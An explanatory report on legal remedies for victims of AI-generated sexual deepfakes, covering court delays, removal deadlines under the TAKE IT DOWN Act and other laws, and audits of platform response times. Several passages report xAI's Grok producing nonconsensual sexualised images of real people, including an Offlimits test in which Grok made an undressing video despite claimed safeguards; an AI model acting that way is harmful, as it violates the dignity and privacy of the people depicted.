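# Fast remedies for victims of AI-generated abuse: takedown, damages, ombudsmen and online tribunals

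## What victims need and why courts are slow

AI-generated abuse is material made or altered with AI that sexualises, impersonates, harasses or defames a real person without their consent. Victims usually want it removed within hours, but courts, the traditional route, take months. Several countries have created faster options alongside the courts: removal deadlines for platforms, public commissioners, ombudsmen, online tribunals and fixed damages.

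A New Jersey case shows most of what makes the problem hard. In 2023 a 14-year-old girl had photos of herself on Instagram, including one taken at the beach. By her account, a boy at her school used an app called ClothOff to turn the beach photo into a nude. The fake kept her face, looked real and spread through group chats, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, reports that her classmates also made pictures of other girls and shared them on Snapchat. She was 17 by the time she sued. The defendants are a British Virgin Islands company and two developers who apparently live in Minsk.

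The picture of her is a sexual deepfake, a realistic intimate image or video of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. ClothOff is a nudification tool, an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Minnesota tried to define this in a statute that took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbade website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images showing an intimate body part that the original photo of an identifiable person did not show. A federal appeals court blocked the statute two months later in a lawsuit involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (The Jakarta Post, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Many laws use a wider category, intimate image abuse, which covers making, sharing or threatening to share real or synthetic intimate images without consent.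 Far fewer laws specifically address other forms of AI-generated abuse, such as a cloned voice that asks a victim's relatives for money or a fake video that shows someone saying a slur.

Nobody has a good count of victims. The best-known figure concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, which from late December 2025 let users of the social network X edit any picture posted there. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Not every sexualised image shows a real person, so the figure is better evidence of how easy the images have become to make than of how many people they hurt.

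### Five needs

"Relief" covers at least five things here, and they run on different clocks.

Victims most urgently need the image taken off the sites where people see it. Next, they need re-uploads prevented, because anyone who saved the picture can post it again. Reporting copies one at a time soon becomes impractical. Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for a US law on the subject, says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

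A victim may also need to know who did it. Without a name, she cannot sue the person or get a protective order, and a school cannot discipline anyone. Removal can destroy the evidence if the platform deletes the post and the account behind it without keeping records, so a good removal procedure has to preserve what it takes down.

Compensation is less urgent, but victims cannot wait indefinitely for it, because it pays for therapy, lost work and perhaps a change of school. In the United States, even the right to claim it is patchy. A bill that would let victims sue people who create or distribute sexual deepfakes of them passed the Senate in January 2026 but had still not passed the House by mid-November.

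The last need is support from someone who believes the victim, knows which form goes to which company and will sit through the process with her. Courts do not provide this, and victims describing what helped them give it more weight than lawyers tend to.

### The chain from model to payment firm

Several parties stand between a photograph and the harm it does, and each can help with some of the needs and not others.

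| Actor | Part in the abuse | What it could do for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and releases it or offers it as a service | Make the model refuse such requests, unless copies already run elsewhere |
| Nudification tool | Turns the photograph into a fake nude, sometimes with another company's model | Stop processing her pictures, disclose who used the tool |
| Uploader | Posts or sends the image; may also have made it | Delete it, pay damages |
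| Platform | Hosts and spreads the image | Remove it, block copies, identify the account |
| Search engine | Leads people to the image, often from the victim's name | Drop the result |
| App store | Distributes the tool | Delist it |
| Payment firm | Collects the tool's fees | Cut off its income |

The caveat in the first row concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer change what that copy does.

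In the New Jersey case, the developer, tool and platform have different operators, spread over at least three jurisdictions. With Grok, according to the Amsterdam District Court (2026), xAI trains and maintains the model and offers it as an app and a website. The same model answers users inside X, where one button sends any picture to Grok for editing and another posts the result back. Developer, tool and platform are therefore connected closely enough for a single lawsuit to reach all three.

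### Why a court case takes so long

A court can order an image removed, make a platform identify an account holder and award damages. Much of the delay comes before a judge looks at the image.

The claimant first has to find somebody to sue. In June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school over hundreds of sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. They also sued several AI companies that they could not name, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The pictures had been circulating since November 2023, O'Brien (2026) reports in *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students*, so two and a half years passed before the case began. Most claimants sue the people who made and shared the images, and Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, treats the New Jersey girl's suit against the tool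 as rare. A foreign defendant is a problem even for a prominent claimant. Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, asked the High Court in July 2026 to make xAI, a Californian company, build permanent safeguards into Grok after it produced sexualised images of her. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, presents the case as a test of whether an AI firm is liable for its outputs.

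The court papers must then reach the defendant, a step called service. Across borders, this can take months through official channels. Some courts allow service by e-mail, which is faster but less reliable. *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment* (Goldman, 2026) describes an American company that won $13 million from sellers of drain-cleaning tools who failed to respond, then lost the judgment because the e-mailed papers had gone to a spam filter. That case was about product design, but a victim of AI-generated abuse who serves an operator in Minsk by e-mail and wins by default could lose the judgment for the same reason.

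Cost is harder to quantify. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), which covers England and Wales, gives an indirect measure. In October to December 2025, both sides had lawyers in 87% of defended damages claims, compared with 25% of defended claims for a sum of money such as a debt. A deepfake claim falls in the damages category. The New Jersey girl has a Yale law professor, several students and a trial attorney, and most 17-year-olds could not find that help.

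A victim who sues can also lose her anonymity. When a group of women sued xAI over Grok deepfakes of them, the company tried to make them disclose their names. A federal judge in California refused to order this in July 2026 and found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The women still had to litigate the question, and a victim deciding whether to sue cannot know in advance how a court will rule on it.

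Victims who sue also face a long wait for trial. In England and Wales, small claims that went to trial in October to December 2025 had waited a median of 36.1 weeks from issue, and larger claims 57.4 weeks. By April to June 2026, the wait had fallen to 55.9 weeks for larger claims but risen to 41 weeks for small claims, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. The mean waits are longer, at 48.5 weeks for small claims and 69.1 for larger ones, because a few cases take a very long time. Law Gazette reports that defended claims rose by 15% over the year while trials fell by 10%, which does not suggest that waits will soon shorten. Waits are also long in New Zealand's largest city, according to NBR's *Civil litigation wait times approach 700 days in Auckland* (2026).

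These numbers count time from when the court issues the claim, so they exclude the search for a defendant. They also cover only cases that end in a trial, and many end sooner. Of the judgments that English and Welsh courts gave in late 2025, 94% were default judgments, where the defendant never answered. This is weak evidence that abuse victims can get quick judgments, because most of those claims are for money and bulk users of the courts account for much of the volume. A default judgment against someone who has ignored the court also does not by itself remove a picture.

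### The courts' own fast track

Courts have long been able to grant interim injunctions in emergencies. These are orders made before trial, on a provisional view of the facts, to stop harm that a later judgment could not undo. The Dutch case against Grok shows what such an order can achieve when nearly everything goes right.

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The European Commission had opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. Offlimits sent xAI and two X companies a demand letter on 4 February and got no reply. On 19 February it asked the Amsterdam court for an urgent hearing, and the court that day set one for 12 March. Offlimits served the papers on 24 February. The companies' lawyers replied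 on 6 March, "categorically" rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent.

On 9 March Offlimits tested Grok's safeguards by giving it a photograph of a real man and asking for a video of him undressing. Grok made one without checking whether he had agreed. The video raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards, which was enough for an interim order, so the judge did not have to settle how well they worked in general. On 26 March the judge barred xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and barred the two X companies from offering Grok on the platform while it did so. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 per day of non-compliance, up to €10 million.

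The order came 35 days after the application and 50 days after the demand letter. The court awarded Offlimits €2,226.57 in costs, including €735 for the court fee and €1,177 for solicitors. Two solicitors ran the case, so the actual bill was very probably much higher.

Several of the usual obstacles were missing. The defendants could be identified and located, and they had lawyers. European data protection law lets people sue at home over the misuse of their data, which settled most of the question of jurisdiction. A Dutch rule also allows a foundation to sue in the public interest, so no victim had to appear in court or give her name. A schoolgirl facing an anonymous uploader has none of these advantages. The order also applies only to future conduct, so it does not require anyone to find and delete the pictures that users had already made and posted.

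England and Wales have a fast remedy, the interim privacy injunction, but hardly anyone applies for one. The High Court considered ten applications for new injunctions in the first half of 2025 and granted eight, then considered three in the second half and granted one. Those thirteen applications covered privacy disputes of every kind, in a year when the county courts received 1.9 million claims. In British Columbia, an online tribunal can order the removal of intimate images.

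### What an hour is worth

Whether 35 days is fast depends on how quickly people view a picture. Suppose the number of views still to come halves every h hours. Removing the picture after t hours then prevents a share 2^(−t/h) of all its views. With h = 24, removal after 6 hours prevents 84% of the views, after 48 hours 25%, and after five days 3%.

The 24 hours is an assumption, and for at least one platform it looks much too generous. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, followed the view counts of about 5,000 posts on Twitter (now X) for eleven hours in January 2023 and checked them again after a day. The median post had collected half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes, and the mean half-life was 131.6 minutes. Those values change the result a great deal:

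| Removal after | h = 24 hours (assumed) | h = 131.6 minutes (mean) | h = 79.5 minutes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 73% | 59% |
| 6 hours | 84% | 15% | 4% |
| 48 hours | 25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 days | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Based on the Twitter figures, if a platform takes two days or even one working day to act, nearly everyone who will see the original post has already seen it.

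The true figures probably lie between the columns, because steady halving leaves too few late views. Pfeffer and colleagues also compared view counts at one day and at three, and about a third of the posts had gained more than 10% in between. About one in twenty had gained more than half, so at least a third of their views came after the first day. An abusive image that takes off may well behave like these posts. The sample was ordinary Twitter traffic, with a median of 7 views in the first half hour, which differs from a fake nude of a classmate shared in a group chat.

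A sounder method does not assume a fixed half-life. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the US Capitol riot, uses similar posts that stayed up to estimate the total engagement each removed post would have received, then subtracts what it had already received. According to the study, this still overstates how much engagement the removals prevented, because some posts stayed online for up to a day after the last measurement.

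These calculations cover a single post. Views start again with each re-upload, and ten copies on ten sites need ten removals. A page that appears in searches for the victim's name may draw only a few visitors a month, but one of them may be an employer, and the visits may not decline over time. For these harms, removal on the fifth day is worth far more than 3%.

The formula also leaves out the distress of knowing that the image is online. A girl who walks into school not knowing who has seen it is harmed even when nobody is looking at it. That distress does not fade as views decline, and it can continue after the image is removed if nobody tells her it is gone.

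## Legal deadlines for platforms to remove content

A removal deadline is the time a law gives a platform to take content down after a valid report or order. The victim deals only with the company that hosts the picture, so she does not need the uploader's name or a lawyer. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown in it. President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, and platforms then had a year to set up a procedure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, has enforced the duty since 19 May 2026.

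The act also makes publishing such images a federal crime, but the crime is narrower than the removal duty. To convict someone who published a sexual deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. A victim requesting removal doesn't have to show either, but she must state in good faith that she did not consent to the image. Platforms therefore have to remove some images whose publishers could not be convicted. The criminal law is broader in one way, because it also covers threats. Threatening to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months in prison, but the victim has nothing to report to a platform until the image appears.

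### Filing a report

Only the person shown in the image, or someone she has authorised, can make the request. Congress did not define who counts as authorised. A lawyer with a signed letter clearly does and a parent acting for a young child very probably does, but a teacher who finds a fake of a pupil would need permission first. The person must also be identifiable from her face, her likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, in the image. Sexual deepfakes nearly always meet this requirement because they are made to show a recognisable face, but a real photograph cropped at the neck may not.

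The request must be in writing and include a physical or electronic signature, contact details, and enough information for the platform to find the image. It must also include a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform check this.

A person requesting removal under the Take It Down Act does not have to prove their identity, file a police report or explain how they know the image is fake. American copyright law has a similar takedown procedure, but it requires the sender to declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. The Take It Down Act has no such requirement. A frightened teenager can therefore complete the form alone, but so can someone who wants a lawful picture removed.

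Locating the image is often the hardest part of a removal request. A link is enough for a public post, but the New Jersey girl's picture spread through group chats, and a victim outside the chat may have only a screenshot from a friend. Congress asked for information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the image, and a platform could argue that a screenshot without an account name does not meet that standard.

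Platforms must post a plain-language notice that explains how to file a request. In its guide for businesses, the FTC also suggests putting a report button on the photo or video itself. It asks platforms to consider people who have no account, since the act protects them too. Victims often learn about a picture on a site they have never used.

### When the clock starts

The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. Weekends count because Congress set the limit in hours and made no exception for them. The platform must also act "as soon as possible", so 48 hours is formally the maximum, although the FTC seems unlikely to pursue a company that took 40.

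An incomplete request does not start the two-day deadline. If the victim forgets to sign, or links to the uploader's profile instead of the post, the platform can treat the request as invalid, and the act does not require it to tell her. The FTC recommends in its guide that platforms number each request and tell people whether they have removed the image and, if not, why. Platforms do not have to follow this advice, so a victim may wait two days before learning that the deadline never started.

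The legal deadline also starts only when the victim sends a valid request, after the harm has begun. Suppose someone posts a fake at 6 p.m. on Friday. The victim hears about it at noon on Saturday and sends a valid request at 8 p.m. The platform has until 8 p.m. on Monday, 74 hours after the post. If the views still to come halve every 24 hours, removal at the deadline prevents about 12% of all views. A two-hour deadline would have prevented about 45%. With the much shorter Twitter half-life, nearly all the views would have happened in the 26 hours she took to learn of the post and find the form, so neither deadline could have prevented many.

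### What the platform has to remove

The act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal statute, which covers exposed genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, certain images involving sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. The definition does not cover a fake that puts a woman in a bikini, a cloned voice, or a fake video of someone shouting a slur.

It is less certain than most summaries suggest that the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers sexual deepfakes. The criminal part of the act treats authentic images and "digital forgeries" as separate offences, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service sets out both readings in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. Courts usually assume that different terms in a law have different meanings, which would limit the removal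 duty to real images. But the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and it adds the word "authentic" when it means real images only. The reading that includes deepfakes seems clearly better, since the full name of the act mentions them and the FTC applies the duty to them. Courts don't have to follow the FTC, though, and a platform facing a large penalty would have a reason to challenge that reading.

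Congress also limited the term "digital forgery" to images that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not tell from real ones. A crude collage does not qualify. A realistic fake labelled "AI-generated" is harder to classify, and the label would do little to comfort the woman pictured.

The duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content. It also applies to any service that regularly publishes or hosts intimate images without consent, including "revenge porn" sites that select their own material. Internet access providers and e-mail are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. Congress also let the FTC enforce the duty against non-profit operators, which it normally cannot pursue. Search engines do not fit the definition well because they mainly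 point to other people's sites, so a victim whose name brings up the picture in search results may have to rely on the search company's own policy.

The largest doubt is whether the removal duty covers private messages. Congress listed messages among the kinds of user content that make a service a covered platform, and the FTC's guide names messaging services. But a victim can demand removal only of an image "published" on the platform, and the act does not define the word. The Congressional Research Service notes that "publish" ordinarily means to make something generally known. A court might conclude that sending a picture to one other person is not publishing it. At least one federal court, in a case about another section of the same communications law, has interpreted publication more broadly to include Twitter's direct messages. A group chat of 200 pupils falls somewhere between a message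 to one person and general publication, and group chats are the most important setting for school cases.

### Copies

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies" of the image. Each adjective limits the victim's protection. A copy that someone has cropped, mirrored or overlaid with text is not strictly identical. "Known" could cover every copy of an image once the platform knows about the image, or only the copies it has already noticed. On the narrower reading, a company benefits from not looking for copies. Congress did not explain what effort is reasonable for a company with thousands of engineers or for a forum with two volunteers.

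The FTC reads the duty broadly, telling platforms in its guide that they must find and remove duplicates and that people who report an image do not have to report the copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, also describes the duty as removing the image and its duplicates. This reading makes much more sense for victims, but it is an agency's view of a phrase that no judge has yet interpreted.

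The act does not require a platform to watch for an image after removing it, so platforms have no "stay-down" duty to stop removed content from being uploaded again. The FTC only invites companies to consider matching technology for that purpose. Each platform is also responsible only for its own service.

### If the platform ignores the request

The FTC can treat a failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Neither the act nor the FTC's guide explains how to count violations. If each ignored image counts as one violation, a site that ignored requests to remove 100 images would face up to about $5.3 million. A penalty of that size could close a small company but would have little financial effect on a large one, although a large company would also have to consider the publicity and a court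 order.

The act gives the victim no claim of her own against the platform. She can report it to the FTC, which uses complaints to decide whom to investigate but does not rule on her image. Any penalty goes to the government. The FTC's advice page for victims says that only platforms can take the pictures down. If the picture is still up after 48 hours, she has no quick way under American law to get it removed. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds criminal deepfake rules in almost every state, so she can go to the police. She can also sue the uploader under the 2022 statute if she knows who it is, but it is unsettled whether that statute covers deepfakes.

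Platforms could raise two defences to the removal duty that courts have not yet considered. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online services from many kinds of liability for what their users post. Congress did not say how the new duty relates to Section 230. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company facing FTC enforcement might claim this immunity, and the FTC might answer that Congress had implicitly set it aside. A company could also argue that the duty violates the constitutional protection of speech. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, but those laws did not include a removal procedure.

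That argument would probably focus on lawful pictures. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable if the facts made its publication appear unlawful, while one that keeps an unlawful image risks a penalty. The act gives uploaders no right to file a counter-notice, the formal objection that copyright law allows. Cautious companies therefore have a strong incentive to remove first, which suits most victims and worries free-speech groups.

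### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, Reddit and X. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* repeats the business guide almost word for word. On 19 May, the FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where victims can report a platform that failed to act on a valid request or that has no way to make one (FTC, 2026). On the form, victims identify the platform, say where the image is and describe what happened when they asked for its removal. One report can cover up to five images if they are on the same platform, according to the FTC's instructional video.

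The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudification tools. The letters are not formal findings, but they are the firmest step the agency is known to have taken. In its template letter, the FTC tells each recipient that staff have reason to believe the site is a covered platform and offers people no way to request removal. The recipient has 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply.

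Nudification tools are an odd target for the letters because the law can do little to them. The fault cited in the letters is the missing request form, so a site could add one and keep turning photographs into nudes. A form may not help victims much either, because many tools deliver the picture to one customer, who downloads it and posts it elsewhere. A picture that only the customer has seen may not count as "published" on the tool's site, and by the time the victim learns of it, the harmful copy is somewhere else, such as a group chat.

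The agency had some power over such sites before the act. In a 2018 case against Emp Media, it alleged that disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without their consent broke the general law on unfair practices. The new act adds a deadline and penalties for missing it. In September 2026 the FTC published another alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. By early December 2026, more than six months after the removal duty took effect, the agency does not appear to have brought a case over it, so no company appears to have been penalized under the act for ignoring a victim. Federal investigations often take longer than that, so the lack of a case is weak evidence about whether platforms are complying.

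### The European approach: a procedure without a number

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets one procedure for every kind of illegal content and no fixed deadline for removing it. The Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024 (The Irish Times, *Hate speech inciting violence now potentially illegal under EU law, regulator says*, 2024). Article 16 of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022) allows any person or organisation to notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, so a friend or a teacher can report a picture without the victim's authorisation.

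The notice must contain more than the American request, including an explanation of why the content is illegal. The sender must also give the content's exact location, normally a web address, and confirm that she believes the notice is accurate. She must include her name and e-mail address unless the report concerns child sexual abuse. A victim of a cloned voice or a defamatory video can use this procedure if the material is illegal under EU or national law.

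The company must confirm receipt of a notice and report its decision "without undue delay", and decide in a "timely" and diligent manner. The pressure to act comes mostly from liability. Hosting services are normally exempt from liability for users' content unless they know it is illegal. A notice counts as giving them this knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A woman's report of a fake nude of herself should usually meet this standard, although a moderator cannot tell from the picture whether she consented. Fines for breaches of the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

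The European procedure gives uploaders more protection. A platform that removes a post as illegal must explain its reasons to the uploader, who can contest them. Platforms must also temporarily stop handling notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post. Because a notice concerns specific items, a victim normally has to list the web address of each copy.

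The later Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, obliges EU member states to make sharing intimate images without consent a crime, including manipulated material that makes a person appear to engage in sexual activity (Digital Policy Alert, *Passed EU Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence*). Article 23 requires states to ensure the prompt removal of such material from public view, including through binding orders to hosting services. States must have national legislation implementing the directive in place by 14 June 2027. Its provisions on victims' rights apply regardless of the victim's gender, and it binds Ireland, which opted in, but not Denmark (Council of the EU, 2024). The directive sets minimum rules, so a country that wanted a removal deadline in hours would have to set one in its own law, as far as the Digital Services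 Act allows.

### Britain and Asia

Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required services to run systems that take down illegal content "swiftly" once they know of it. Sharing intimate images without consent is among the offences they must prioritise. In February 2026 ministers announced a fixed 48-hour limit for removing these images, which they planned to add through the Crime and Policing Bill. They also wanted victims to have to report an image only once.

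India has set the shortest deadlines. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had two hours, down from 24, to act on a person's complaint about nude or sexual material depicting them or material impersonating them. This rule expressly covers artificially morphed images. Platforms must obey court and government orders within three hours, down from 36. South Korea requires online services to delete illegally filmed images and sexual deepfakes "without delay" after a report. Since April 2025, Japan has required the largest platforms to answer removal requests within seven days, but they may refuse.

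The British and Asian entries below describe the rules as of early 2026, when several of these governments were still changing them.

| Law | Deadline | Content covered | Trigger | Sanction | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act (in force May 2026) | 48 hours | Intimate images, real or (per the FTC) synthetic | Victim's request | Up to $53,088 per violation | Disputed |
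| EU, Digital Services Act (February 2024) | None; "timely" decision | Anything illegal | Anyone's notice | Loss of liability exemption; fines up to 6% of turnover | Mostly not |
| EU, Directive 2024/1385 (national law due June 2027) | "Promptly" | Intimate and manipulated images, some other online abuse | Measures in national law, including official orders | Left to national law | No |
| UK, Online Safety Act (March 2025) | "Swiftly"; 48 hours announced for intimate images | Illegal content | User's report or the service's own knowledge | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Yes, but not e-mail or SMS |
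| India, amended IT Rules (February 2026) | 2 hours; 3 hours for orders | Nudity, sexual content, impersonation; orders cover other unlawful content | Victim's complaint; court or government order | Loss of immunity for users' content | Yes, on the wording |
| South Korea, Telecommunications Business Act | "Without delay" | Illegally filmed images, sexual deepfakes | Report from the victim or a designated body | Share of revenue; criminal penalties | No |
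| Japan, Information Distribution Platform Act (April 2025) | 7 days to answer | Content that infringes a person's rights | Victim's request | Official order, then fines | No |
| Singapore, Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act (passed 2025) | Set in each direction | Listed online harms, including intimate image abuse | Direction from a commission | Criminal penalties | – |

The laws differ most in practice in how they treat messaging. Japan and South Korea limit the duty to content open to the public, which protects private correspondence but leaves out class group chats. India's wording also covers content that a service only transmits. However, a company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, so in many cases it can act only on what a member of the chat sends it.

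### One deadline or several

A single fixed deadline is easy for a victim to remember, and both she and the regulator can tell when the platform has missed it. Under a standard such as "timely", she would have to show that four days was unreasonable for that company and that kind of content, and a company with a backlog could easily find a reason for the delay. The United States could set one deadline because it regulated one narrow kind of material. The European Union would struggle to do the same for a procedure that also covers counterfeit goods and hate speech.

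India sets different deadlines depending on the kind of content and who demands its removal. The argument for this is that moderators can judge some content just by looking at it. A nude picture is easy to recognise, and if the woman in it has complained, there is little left to investigate. A fake video of a politician accepting a bribe may be defamation or satire, and deciding which requires context that nobody can gather in two hours. On this argument, the shortest deadlines should apply to the material that is easiest to judge, which includes the worst of the abuse.

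India does not quite follow that logic, because its two-hour limit also covers impersonation. A parody account is a form of impersonation, and a moderator with two hours may well delete it to be safe. Very short limits also favour companies with staff on duty around the clock, since a volunteer who runs a forum can miss a two-hour deadline while asleep. When deadlines vary by type of content, a fake image of someone in underwear may fall outside the fast category that covers fake nudes, and people go on sharing it while the victim argues about its classification.

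For sexual deepfakes, the better design is probably a fixed limit shorter than 48 hours for large platforms, with more time for small ones.

### A victim's report or an official's order

Laws also differ on who decides whether an image must be removed. If the law requires only a report from the victim, the company decides, and the process can start within minutes of her finding the image. But the company doesn't know either party and has its own interests, so it may remove too much or ignore her report.

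When a court or public authority orders removal, someone independent decides whether the content is illegal. Under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, an order must identify its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, give its location and tell both the company and the uploader how to challenge it. It should cover no more territory than its purpose requires. The company must then tell the authority without undue delay what it has done. This process is fairer to the uploader and leaves the platform little to argue about, but the victim must first persuade an official. India's three-hour deadline for obeying an order starts only after she has succeeded.

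In the European Union, a national regulator can also give an organisation the status of trusted flagger if it has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of platforms and reports accurately. Under Article 22, online platforms must give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. A charity that supports victims could apply, and its staff could then write the legal explanation and collect the web addresses that a victim would otherwise have to prepare herself. The flagger must publish yearly figures on its notices and how each company responded, and a regulator can withdraw the status if its notices prove careless. The platform still decides whether to remove the content, and Article 22 sets no deadline in hours.

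## How fast platforms remove reported content, and what they remove wrongly

The evidence on how long platforms take to remove abuse is much better than the evidence on wrongful removal of lawful content, because researchers and regulators have tested how platforms handle genuine reports, but almost nobody has tested how they handle false ones.

### The Michigan audit of X

The clearest evidence on delay predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In 2024, University of Michigan researchers posted nude images on X, reported them in two different ways and timed the company's response (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024). To avoid using real victims' pictures, they used an AI model to make five images of women who do not exist, each nude from the waist up with her face visible. They used facial-recognition and reverse-image services to check that the images matched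 nobody.

Ten new accounts each posted all five images, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers then waited at least ten days, partly to see whether X would find the images itself, and it did not. They reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibited, and the posts from the other five as copyright infringement. They sent the reports in the names of invented women who matched the faces. The sender wrote in the nudity reports that the photo showed her, and in the copyright reports that she owned it. In both, she wrote that she did not consent to its being posted.

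| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 20.3 hours on average; about 13 at the fastest, 25 at the slowest | – |
| Effect on the uploaders | Temporary suspension of all five accounts | None, and no notice of the reports |

X's policy at the time covered sexual deepfakes and called for immediately and permanently suspending whoever first posted them. In a trial run, the team also posted the same picture twice and reported one copy for copyright infringement. X removed that copy and left the other up, even when the same account had posted both.

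The gap between the two groups is too large to be chance, but the 25 reports in each group may amount to only about five independent ones. X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it probably handled each woman's reports as a batch. If none of 25 independent reports led to a removal, the true removal rate would be below about 11%, with 95% confidence. With only five independent reports, that limit would rise to about 45%.

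The posts also had a median of only 7 views in three weeks, so a company that reviews the most-viewed reported posts first might never have got to them. A fake of a girl that her classmates are passing round may have few viewers too, and could be missed for the same reason.

Even the copyright reports did not get posts removed quickly enough to stop most people from seeing a popular one. If a post's remaining views halve every 24 hours, removing it after 20.3 hours prevents about 56% of its views. With the mean half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues measured on Twitter, it prevents about 0.2%.

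### Tests since then

X has since added an option to report a post under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Indicator's reporters checked the reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the May 2026 deadline. They found some way to report intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Bluesky, a social network, accepted reports only from people with an account. Victims may also struggle to find the right form, because advertisements for paid removal services can push official forms down the search results. These findings cover only whether a victim can file a report. Nobody appears to have repeated the Michigan audit since the 48-hour duty began, so outsiders cannot tell whether X now meets it.

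X still had images to remove in 2026. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. In about 3% of these, Grok had sexualised a real person without consent, and nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. This happened throughout the period, including after 6 March, when the companies' lawyers assured Offlimits that it was no longer possible. About 42% of the cases involved removing clothes or adding nudity, and many others involved revealing outfits or poses. Images from another 1,436 conversations had become unavailable, perhaps because users had deleted them or X had removed them, so the study gives no removal rate.

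Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has the best recent figures on response times. It runs "mystery shopper" tests, in which testers report posts that break a platform's own rules and record whether and when the company acts. In 2024 the five large international platforms took an average of 5 to 10 days to act. The companies had claimed considerably faster times in their own annual reports (Chia, 2025, *More than half of reports of harm not dealt with*). IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025* compares those results with a second round and also covers HardwareZone, a local forum.

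| Service | Valid reports acted on, 2024 | Valid reports acted on, 2025 | Average days to act, 2024 | Average days to act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 53% | 81% | 9 | 4 |
| HardwareZone | 89% | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Instagram | 2% | 54% | 7 | 4 |
| TikTok | 39% | 25% | 5 | 4 |
| X | 54% | 74% | 10 | 5 |
| YouTube | 46% | 68% | 5 | 4 |

Even after improving, the five large platforms took at least twice as long as the American limit for intimate images. If a picture's daily views halve every 24 hours, removing it after four days prevents about 6% of its total views. HardwareZone was the fastest and most accurate service in both years, which weakens the common assumption that small sites need more time. TikTok left up three out of four posts that broke its own rules. It also rejected users' reports of some terrorist videos but removed the videos after IMDA flagged them.

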